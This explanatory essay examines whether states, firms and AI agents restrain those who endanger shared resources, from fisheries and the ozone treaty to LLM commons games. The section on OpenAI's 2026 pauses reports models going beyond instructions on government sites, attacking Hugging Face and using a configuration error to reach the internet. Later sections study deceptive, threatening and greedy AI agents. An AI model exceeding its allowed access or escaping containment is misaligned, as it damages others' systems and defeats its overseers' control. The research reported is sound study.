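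Teams in six countries tested community monitoring more directly by introducing it in 400 randomly chosen communities and comparing them with 347 others. Tara Slough and her colleagues reported the coordinated trials in 2021. Most of the 400 communities took up regular monitoring within a year. Across the six sites, monitoring modestly reduced use of the shared resources and made users more satisfied and better informed. Because the communities were chosen at random, earlier differences in cooperation are much less likely to explain the improvement. The modest effect suggests that noticing misuse helps, but that restraint also depends on much else.

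Some people's willingness to cooperate also carries over from games to real resources. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a contribution game with people who fished a lake in north-eastern Brazil. Those who contributed more in the game used nets with a wider mesh, which let young fish escape and breed, even though they could not keep less careful fishers off the lake.

The world's marine fisheries give a rough idea of how often such restraint falls short. The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations estimated in 2025 that 35.5% of the fish stocks it assessed were overfished, compared with about 10% in 1974. An overfished stock is too small to support the largest lasting catch, but it has not necessarily collapsed. Small and large stocks count equally in this figure, and about 77% of the fish landed came from stocks that were not overfished. About 93% of stocks in the Northeast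 Pacific were within sustainable limits, compared with about 35% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Warming seas and natural variation also affect fish numbers, so not every overfished stock is a failure of restraint, and some healthy stocks may be healthy only because few people want to catch them.

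## Do states and companies restrain those who endanger common stability?

Villagers who manage a forest together can usually turn to a government when they can't settle a dispute themselves. States have no government above them, and companies can take risks that no government yet knows how to control. States and companies are therefore a closer match than villagers for powerful agents that have only one another to restrain them.

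### Coalitions against a would-be dominator

Most states depend on an international order in which no single state can dictate to the rest. According to balance-of-power theory, a state that tries to dominate will drive the others to arm and ally against it, and will fail. This theory applies the argument about reckless strategies to conquest, and historians can check it against thousands of years of evidence.

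Modern Europe fits the theory fairly well, since coalitions defeated Napoleon and later defeated Germany twice. But resistance was often slow. Defeating revolutionary France and Napoleon took seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815, partly because France could beat its opponents or make peace with them one at a time. Prussia left the first coalition in 1795 and stayed out of the fighting for eleven years. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied five centuries of European alliances and found that great powers tended to ally against the leading land power only once it had become exceptionally strong. They found no such tendency against the leading sea power.

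Scholars developed balance of power theory largely from European history, so that history is a weak test of it. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) looked elsewhere in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, reporting eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years, including the ancient Near East, Greece, India and China, the rise of Rome, the Americas before and after European contact, and East Asia up to 1900. In most of these systems, one state eventually dominated. Assyria, Rome, the Maurya empire in India and the Qin in China all overcame their rivals, and the team concluded that international systems have no general tendency towards balance.

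The victims often tried to resist. Victoria Tin-bor Hui describes the Chinese case in *Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), a collection of case studies. Qin's rivals repeatedly formed alliances against it, but Qin bribed ministers, offered separate deals and attacked the members one by one. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the last six rival states. The best-known success is Greece's defeat of the Persian invasion of 480 BCE, but the victors' monument at Delphi names only 31 of several hundred city-states. Many of the others stayed neutral or joined Persia.

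Wohlforth and colleagues attribute the failures partly to free riding and partly to doubt about which state was the real danger. That doubt often lasted until the dangerous state was too strong to stop. Rivals were also slow to copy the reforms that had strengthened it. Where no state came to dominate, it was often because conquerors could not govern and tax what they had conquered, or because new states entered the system from outside, and neither obstacle depends on resistance by the potential victims.

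Resistance may also stop once one state is far enough ahead, as Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued about the United States after the Cold War. Stuenkel (2015) summarises their position as being that the usual constraints on a leading state's security policy largely stop working once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold. Each potential resister then expects to lose and can see that the others expect to lose too.

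### Trade and the war of 1914

Trade gives states another reason to avoid war, because fighting destroys commerce that both sides need. Before the First World War, the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, since modern economies were so interdependent that the victor would suffer along with the loser. Britain and Germany still went to war in 1914, although they were among each other's most important trading partners.

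Angell was largely right about the damage war would do, but that damage did not deter the governments that feared something worse. A state that would lose 10 units of trade by fighting and gain 5 will avoid war, unless it expects to lose 50 by backing down. In July 1914, several governments believed they would lose their allies or their standing as great powers if they backed down.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu dispute that the outbreak of war in 1914 is evidence against the idea that trade restrains states. They point out that the crisis began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which had weaker economic ties to one another than the western powers did, and that alliances then drew the others in. In their view, trade had helped to settle earlier crises among the states that traded most. Even so, a state that settles its own disputes peacefully can still join a war that began elsewhere.

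Statistical studies have not settled whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that pairs of countries that trade more, relative to the size of their economies, fight less. Katherine Barbieri, using different measures, found that very close trading partners had more military disputes. Conflict also reduces trade, so peaceful pairs may trade more because they are at peace. When Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for this in 2004, trade's pacifying effect disappeared. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that the effect returned once the analysis also properly accounted for countries' size and distance apart.

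A 2008 study by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig suggests why both sides find support. Two countries were less likely to go to war the more they traded with each other, but more likely the more they traded with everyone else, because a country with many other partners loses less by fighting one of them. A growing world economy can therefore raise the total damage a war would do while reducing what any two countries would lose by fighting each other.

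### A failing fund and its creditors

Banks and investment funds depend on markets where they can sell assets at orderly prices. If a large fund collapses and its lenders all sell its assets, prices fall for every other owner of similar assets. In 1998, this danger led a group of private firms to act together.

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) began 1998 with nearly $5 billion of its own capital and had borrowed about 25 times as much, so a 4% fall in the value of its assets would have wiped it out. When Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August, investors fled from risky assets, and LTCM lost most of its capital within weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the main creditors together. On 23 September, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion, none of it public money, in exchange for 90% of the fund.

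According to a later US government report, LTCM estimated that its default might cost its 17 largest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion, or roughly $180 million to $290 million each on average. Eleven firms contributed $300 million each, so each paid at least as much as the average direct loss they hoped to avoid. But they were also buying a fund that might recover, as it did, and protecting themselves against a wider panic. Three firms gave less, and Bear Stearns gave nothing, although it too would benefit from calm markets.

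The creditors acted out of self-interest, but a public authority had brought them into one room where each could see what the others were offering. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, they could reach an agreement instead of guessing what the others would do. But the rescue came very late. The same firms had competed to lend to LTCM on generous terms without asking to see its total borrowing, and their intervention limited the damage from LTCM's recklessness but did not prevent the recklessness itself.

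Before the 2008 financial crisis, the firms that might have restrained reckless lenders were making similar bets themselves. Large American investment banks held around $30 of assets for every dollar of capital, and many of those assets were tied to risky mortgages. Charles Prince, who then ran Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that his bank had to keep dancing while the music was playing. A bank that held back would have lost business to its rivals and still been exposed to the crash they might cause.

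In September 2008, the New York Federal Reserve called the heads of the big banks together again, this time over the investment bank Lehman Brothers. They agreed in outline to take on some of its bad assets if another bank bought the rest, but the sale fell through and Lehman went bankrupt. The potential rescuers were short of capital and unsure which of them would fail next. The creditors' success in 1998 had depended on one fund being in trouble while most of its lenders were sound. After Lehman's bankruptcy, governments rescued much of the banking system with public money and later forced banks to hold more capital.

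### Debris in orbit

Satellite operators share the space around the Earth, where a fragment a few centimetres across can destroy a spacecraft. On 15 November 2021, Russia fired a missile at Cosmos 1408, one of its own disused satellites, and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The debris endangered all seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, and they had to shelter in the capsules that could take them home.

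Many governments condemned the test, but none is known to have imposed a penalty specifically for it. The United States responded in April 2022 by promising not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. That December, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the same commitment. The resolution is not legally binding.

The vote looks less impressive given which states supported it. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with missiles of this kind, only the United States voted in favour. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Most of the 155 had no such weapon, so they gave up little by voting in favour and could not retaliate in kind. The American commitment was self-restraint, but it required fairly little of a country that had already shown it could hit a satellite and that relies on satellites more than any other.

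The resolution may still discourage future tests somewhat by making them more embarrassing. But a government that thinks such a test is worth the debris, as China did in 2007 and Russia did in 2021, has so far had little to fear from the other users of orbit.

### The ozone layer and the climate

Governments worked together to protect the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Governments agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later tightened the agreement until it phased out almost all ozone-depleting substances. Every UN member state has joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

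The United States had reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites an official American estimate from the time that unilateral cuts would bring the country $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. If the whole world took part, its benefits would rise to $3,575 billion. When one large agent gains about 65 times what it spends by acting alone, free riding is a much smaller obstacle than usual. The cost was low because chemical companies, led by DuPont, could develop substitutes, and a ban would create a market for them.

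Countries with less to gain might still have stayed out and attracted the factories that others closed. The protocol therefore banned members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that did not join. Those outside would lose both suppliers and customers. Wealthier countries also agreed in 1990 to pay the extra costs of poorer ones. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions were credible because applying them benefited members by keeping production from moving abroad. Joining became the better choice once enough others had joined.

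Monitoring has also worked against cheats at least once. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and his colleagues, working outside China, reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply.

Climate policy has lacked strong trade penalties and, until recently, cheap substitutes for fossil fuels. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 when its emissions were far above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by leaving the treaty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Carbon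 dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990.

Almost every industry uses fossil fuels, whereas far fewer factories made CFCs. Cutting emissions therefore costs each country far more than phasing out CFCs did, and most of the benefit goes to other countries. A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would cover nearly all goods and also hurt the countries imposing it. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty, a small tariff that members of a "climate club" would charge on all imports from non-members. In his model, almost no country makes substantial cuts without the tariff, but a tariff of a few percent can hold together a large club with a moderate carbon price. A higher carbon price makes it harder to keep members.

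The European Union began to apply a limited version in 2026, charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods. The price of solar power fell by about nine tenths during the 2010s, so some countries now replace fossil fuels just to save money. The comparison suggests that governments can protect an environment better by changing what restraint costs than by hoping that victims will resist. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because restraint was already cheap and the penalty for staying out made it cheaper than refusing to join.

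### Sabotage as a deterrent in AI development

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied balance-of-power reasoning to AI. They argued that the first state to build a superintelligence might become strong enough to dominate all others, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either danger would give its rivals reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

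A state could sabotage a rival's AI project by quietly corrupting a training run, attacking a data centre's power supply with malicious software or, as a last resort, bombing the building. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that because a data centre is easy to damage and very expensive to replace, a state would expect sabotage and would not make an aggressive bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claims that it already describes the position of the major powers. To make the standoff more stable, it recommends that governments agree on which acts would count as escalation and build data centres away from cities.

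The MAIM argument avoids the problem that members of a large group may leave resistance to others. Only a few states could mount such an attack, and each would expect to lose a great deal if a rival won, so none has much reason to wait for another to act. Critics have mostly questioned whether states would notice a rival's bid in time and could stop it.

Jason Ross Arnold argued that decisive progress might be hard to observe. A country could take the lead through a better algorithm, with no new building for a satellite to photograph, and a rival that misread the signs might attack when no bid for dominance was under way or fail to attack during a real one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney added that no clear event marks the start of such a bid, and that a state could spread its computing over many protected sites. Researchers at the RAND think tank objected to the nuclear comparison because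 a state that launches nuclear weapons can expect devastation in return, whereas one that races ahead in AI risks a delay of uncertain length. Its rival must also strike first, on uncertain evidence, and risk starting a war.

In reply, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence does not need perfect information. The largest data centres are hard to hide, states already spy on AI companies, and nuclear powers have deterred one another for decades without precise red lines. They also considered the alternatives worse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them".

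States sometimes sabotage programmes they fear. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But when China was about to test its first nuclear weapon in 1964, American officials considered an attack, approached the Soviet Union about it and decided not to act. Governments have been more willing to sabotage weak states than strong ones, and a bid for AI dominance would probably come from a very strong one. Patell and Guest note that experts differ greatly on how likely a preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the top of the range.

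### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

Resistance of this kind could itself be disastrous, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centres might lead to nuclear war. Patell and Guest therefore ask whether the United States, if it were ahead, could make an attack less tempting by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". By restraint they mean choosing not to trample others even when it would be easy, so the United States could keep its lead under their proposal.

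Rivals have to believe the promise, which is difficult for two reasons. First, power would shift. Suppose the United States would lose 50 units of reputation and trade by breaking the promise. That loss would deter it from trampling a rival if it would gain only 10 by doing so, but not if powerful AI raised the gain to 1,000. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise now in order to break it later. Second, governments change. Even if rivals trust the current leaders, they may not trust the next ones, or may expect power to corrupt those they do trust.

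Patell and Guest discuss two remedies. The first is a costly signal, which either informs rivals about American intentions or makes aggression less profitable, as a public pledge does when breaking it would bring punishment. They doubt that pledges would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other states might no longer be able to. The second is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. The measures they consider include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for AI systems' behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities.

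They acknowledge that these measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. But a real rival would be unsure whether such power is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 70% probability, taking the earlier ones as given. The chance of being trampled is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the rival would lose 1,000 units by being trampled and 200 by carrying out a successful preventive attack, it does better to attack whenever the chance of being trampled exceeds 20%. Measures that reduced the third probability from 70% to 40% would lower the overall chance to just under 20%, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

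Partial reassurance can therefore be enough, and it may need to last only until the rival catches up. No state has yet tested these measures for powerful AI. Patell and Guest's work is best read as a list of what a credible promise would need, and it gives reasons to doubt that a leading state's promise alone would reassure anyone.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies faced a more immediate form of the problem in 2026, when several of their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Businesses, governments and the AI companies themselves depend on the networks such a model could damage. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

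News reports at first linked OpenAI's training pause to its agents' activity on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal sites over the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, instead attributes the pause to an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, and dates it from 20 September to 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the model had used a configuration error. If OpenAI's dates are right, the pause began several days before the disclosure about government sites, so public reaction to that disclosure cannot have caused it.

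*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, gives two reasons for an earlier pause. The company's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry, and tests suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

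Neither pause stopped the company's progress for long. Within about three weeks of the August announcement, OpenAI had begun to release Astra, and Fortune (2026) reported that its AI agents were producing more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers worked. The September pause lasted eleven days and covered the training and evaluation of the most capable models, but not the products already on sale. OpenAI separately delayed a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

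The pauses were mainly self-restraint. Lawmakers and former employees were pressing AI companies to slow down, but no law or rival company forced OpenAI to stop, and President Trump said during the September pause that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI had its own reasons to pause, since a model that escapes control can damage its maker first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) also reported Altman saying that the focus on safety would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. This second motive resembles holding back because one expects others to resist.

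OpenAI said in August that the security work had caused great expense and delay, and that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as running them. A company that accepts such expense and delay alone gives its competitors an advantage, which limits how long it is likely to hold back. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed with staff a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but that agreement might be difficult. By then the leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, though *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

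When OpenAI resumed its most advanced training, it kept the models off the live internet, and it says a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published at the end of November, proposes safety standards that all developers would share. Such standards would reduce the disadvantage of being careful if somebody enforced them.

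### Keeping cryptographic weaknesses secret

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps passwords, payments and messages private online. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, which mentioned the discoveries in a public announcement on 2 December. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets, and that the government and the companies coordinated their statements to calm fears.

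The companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms in detail. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), those attacks did not affect any system in use.

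The companies argued against slowing this research and did not announce a pause. They said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They did limit the spread of the results, deciding what to disclose in close consultation with the government, so the restraint was partly their own and partly the result of government involvement. They also had a self-interested reason for restraint, because both companies rely on the same cryptography to protect their own systems.

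Secrecy protects the internet only while everyone who finds the weaknesses keeps quiet. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so others may do the same. If ten groups found them and each had an independent 5% chance of misusing or leaking them, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 40%. Neither company can do much to deter a group it doesn't know about.

But the secret does not have to last forever. New "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own cryptography several years from now, but have moved the date up to the first half of 2027. They also support the government's call for others to speed up. As with CFCs, a substitute already exists, so the companies need to hold back only until enough users have adopted it.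 Encrypted messages that attackers have already copied will remain vulnerable even then.

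## Do AI agents protect a resource they share?

Researchers now run many of the experiments described earlier with AI agents instead of people. The agents are usually large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can choose an action when given a description of a situation. An experimenter can repeat a game hundreds of times, change one sentence of the instructions and read the reasons the agents give.

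Much of the research on this question builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and his colleagues published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes from a full lake every month without reducing the stock. Agents using the best model at the time sustained the resource for a full year in fewer than 54% of runs, and most models did far worse.

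Some newer models do well in this game as long as every agent is a cooperative copy of the same model. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025), groups of four GPT-5-mini agents never overfished, and their fish lasted all 12 months in every run. Small groups of AI agents that talk to one another can therefore show restraint without any threat of punishment. Larger groups, scarcer resources and uncooperative members are harder tests.

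### Larger groups and users who copy success

Many AI agents that share a resource will be strangers with no way to negotiate. For example, thousands of assistants might draw on the same online service for different users, and the service would slow down for everyone if too many used it heavily. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modelled cases like this.

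Three inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, were asked to describe strategies in words and then turn them into computer code. Half of the requests were for selfish strategies and half were for strategies that served the group. The code could then play any number of games without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 agents practical.

In the shared-resource game, a full stock holds 4 units per agent. When the stock is full, a restrained agent takes 2 units in a round and a greedy one takes 4. The stock recovers completely if every agent shows restraint, but if all of them are greedy in the same round, it runs out and never recovers. Agents play for 20 rounds and see only how many of them showed restraint in the previous round.

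The game's equations give agents a stronger incentive to be greedy in larger groups. An agent that is greedy once, while all the others show restraint, gains 2 units immediately. Because this leaves less to harvest, the agent then loses about 0.7 units over the following rounds in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64.

Willis and colleagues next simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and told it to be either selfish or group-minded. After a few games, each user compared earnings with another user picked at random and sometimes copied that user's choices. The chance of copying was 50% when the two had earned the same amount, and rose to only 73% when the other user was ahead by the largest possible margin. The table shows where the population settled after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

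| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
| Contributing to a joint project | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster if at least half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Some groups of 4 contain only group-minded strategies by chance, and they do so well that other users copy their strategies. A group of 64 almost always contains a mixture, so selfish strategies profit from the others' restraint and users copy those instead. Although each user is switching to whatever earns more, this leaves users much poorer overall.

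The model mattered as well as the instruction. In the shared-resource game with groups of 4, about 84% of users ended up with Gemini, and nearly half of these had told it to be selfish. Gemini's selfish strategies were mild enough to preserve the resource in such small groups. But in groups of 64, even its group-minded strategies reached only about 50% of the possible range when they played among themselves, a problem that testing in groups of 4 would not have revealed.

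The agents in these games could not identify a greedy agent or act against it. The low welfare in large groups is therefore evidence that self-restraint alone fails there, but it doesn't show whether resisting greedy agents would have worked.

### An energy reserve that patient agents would have kept

Small groups can fail too when a resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a model in charge of four electricity users with a shared energy reserve. Each user needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and can cover 7.25 kWh with its own daytime surplus, so the four together need another 11 kWh. The reserve renews itself fastest when it is half full.

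The instructions told each agent to keep its own electricity running for as long as possible. They warned that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for the group later, but did not ask the agents to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

Groups of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 all kept the shared reserve in good condition when it could renew itself by at least 11 kWh a round. When it could renew by at most 9.17 kWh, it ran effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have made up the difference of less than 2 kWh if each had given up about 0.46 kWh a night, under 5% of its demand. Instead, they used up the reserve and later had to buy power from the grid, with more than 93% of those purchases in the second half of the run.

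Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved it if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but would have drained it, much as the models did, if they valued each round at 90%. At 95%, a benefit ten rounds away counts for about 60% of an immediate one, and at 90% it counts for about 35%.

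These calculations covered only simple policies that stay the same from round to round, so the comparison is approximate. The models may have been short-sighted, misunderstood how the reserve renewed itself, or failed to coordinate, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. But they did damage a reserve they needed for their assigned goal. The hopeful argument that reckless strategies become unstable assumes that agents will at least recognise a threat to what they depend on, and in this game the threat came from their own ordinary use of the reserve.

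Models also cooperate unreliably in games between two agents. In one set of tests, fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves in situations drawn from a catalogue of AI risks, such as an arms race. Both copies cooperated in 44% of the prisoner's dilemmas, but they reached the best joint outcome in 80% of the games of "chicken", where the worst result follows if neither side gives way. Presenting the payoffs as numbers made the best joint outcome somewhat less likely.

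### One uncooperative agent among four

Kulshreshtha and colleagues also tested what happens when one of GovSim's four agents doesn't cooperate. They gave that agent a plan for one of six behaviours: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to seize resources, and panic buying. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote several plans for each behaviour, chose the one that scored best and revised it every round in response to what the other agents had said and done. The figures for the uncooperative agent are averages over all six behaviours.

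| Model | Runs in which the resource survived, all agents cooperative | Runs in which it survived, one uncooperative agent | Average months survived, one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 0% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0% | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 33% | 20% | 4.6 |

Plans scored higher if they would be hard to detect, but the damage did not depend on secrecy. The greedy agent announced that it was taking as much as it could. The threatening agent demanded 25 tonnes a month and promised to empty the lake if anyone objected. Strategies based on greed or moving first destroyed the resource fastest, while deceptive ones took longer.

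The other three agents could respond only by talking and by changing their own catches. The paper describes no way for them to fine, block or expel the uncooperative agent, and the researchers tested no countermeasures. The fall from 100% to 20% therefore shows how much harm one agent can do when the others can hardly resist, but it is weak evidence about whether they would resist if they had the means.

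The punishing agent had no good way to penalise others. In one example, it threatened to take 40 tonnes every month from then on if anyone took more than 8. This would hurt the offender only by ruining the lake for everyone. Punishment was still the least destructive of the six behaviours, because the agent did nothing harmful until another agent broke the limit.

The other agents could sometimes have saved the fish by taking less to make up for the greedy agent's catch. Under GovSim's usual rules, if one agent takes 25 tonnes from a full lake, the others can safely take another 25, or about 8.3 tonnes each. In fully cooperative groups of GPT-5-mini, each agent took 10. Cutting that by a sixth would have preserved the fish, but the greedy agent could then have kept taking three times as much as anyone else. Agents that protect a shared environment this way let reckless agents gain more from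 being reckless.

### Rewards and misdirected fines

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let AI agents sanction one another. In each of the game's 15 rounds, seven agents each join either a group that allows sanctions or one that doesn't, and then decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's joint project. Members of the sanctioning group receive another 20 tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the target 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes away 3.

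In an earlier experiment with the same basic design, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every AI model rewarded more than it punished, giving between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward. Some models still cooperated very well. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than people did, and gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. GPT-4o hardly punished at all, and its agents always contributed more than 5 tokens.

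Preferring rewards to punishments may be enough among agents that already cooperate. It offers less protection against a free rider, which loses nothing by going unrewarded, whereas each punishment takes away three times what the punisher spends. The most successful groups contained no free riders, so they provide little evidence about how those models would have treated one.

Weaker models may punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 in the game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with students around the world. Punishment had raised the students' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the contributions of every Qwen model by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens.

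Three of the six models punished high contributors more than low ones. The largest model did the opposite, and the other two showed almost no pattern. Revenge is a likely reason that people punish cooperators, but it doesn't seem to explain the models' choices. Agents that had just been punished were hardly more likely to punish others in the next round. Two of the three models that targeted high contributors already did so in the first round, when there was nothing to avenge.

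Teo warns that the choice of whom to punish is unstable, since it changed with model size and the wording of the instructions. The models are also old and fairly small. Still, as in some of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, the power to punish did not improve cooperation.

### Gossip against a persistent offender

Agents can also resist an offender by refusing to help it, if they know who it is. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could learn this through gossip. In their main game, one agent can give up a small amount to give another a larger benefit. The two never meet again, so the second can't return the favour, but the first could receive help from a new partner in the next round.

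Suppose that helping costs 1 unit and is worth 5 to the recipient. If everyone helps only those who have never refused to help, an agent that pays 1 now can expect 5 in the next round. It does better to help as long as it values a unit in the next round at more than a fifth of a unit now. In general, cooperation can last if

γ ≥ c/b

where γ is the value of next round's payoff relative to this round's, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the recipient. The condition is useful only if agents know one another's records and the game has no known final round. In a game of fixed length, nobody has a reason to help in the last round, which removes the reason to help in the round before, and so on back to the start.

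Four models built to reason step by step never helped anyone without gossip. When Zhu and colleagues let recipients post public messages about how their partners had behaved, from praise to harsh criticism, the same models helped between 69% and 100% of the time in games with no fixed end.

The researchers also added an agent that never helped and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as reports about it spread. In another test, two agents refused to help anyone, praised each other and spread false complaints about the rest. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than this pair, partly because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

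Hall expected something like this from machines that could track one another's conduct, and the experiment supports him in a favourable case. An agent saves 1 unit by refusing to help an offender, so no agent is tempted to leave the refusing to others. An overfisher doesn't need anyone's help to empty a lake, so gossip alone wouldn't stop it. The others could learn from gossip whom to punish, but some of them would still have to use their own resources to do it.

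### An opponent that only wants to do harm

Punishment works by making an action less profitable, so it should do little to deter an agent that isn't seeking a profit. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared opponents that seek a profit with opponents that don't. Three cooperators and three free riders took part in a joint project, and any player could give up some of its own payoff to punish another. Each side followed a list of rules in plain English. A language model repeatedly rewrote the two lists in turn to find rules that did better against the current opponents.

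In the main experiment, the search favoured rules for free riders that raised their own score. The two sides ended up with almost equal scores of about 0.78, near the top of the game's possible range of 0.1 to 0.8. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the threat of punishment, which free riders could avoid only by contributing something.

The search then favoured free riders' rules only for lowering the cooperators' score. The cooperators averaged about 0.2, close to the minimum. Punishment could still take tokens from the free riders, but their rules no longer had to protect those tokens. This comparison uses only one run of each main version, and software errors spoiled nine of the 30 rounds of rewriting in the second.

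### Laws that agents write for themselves

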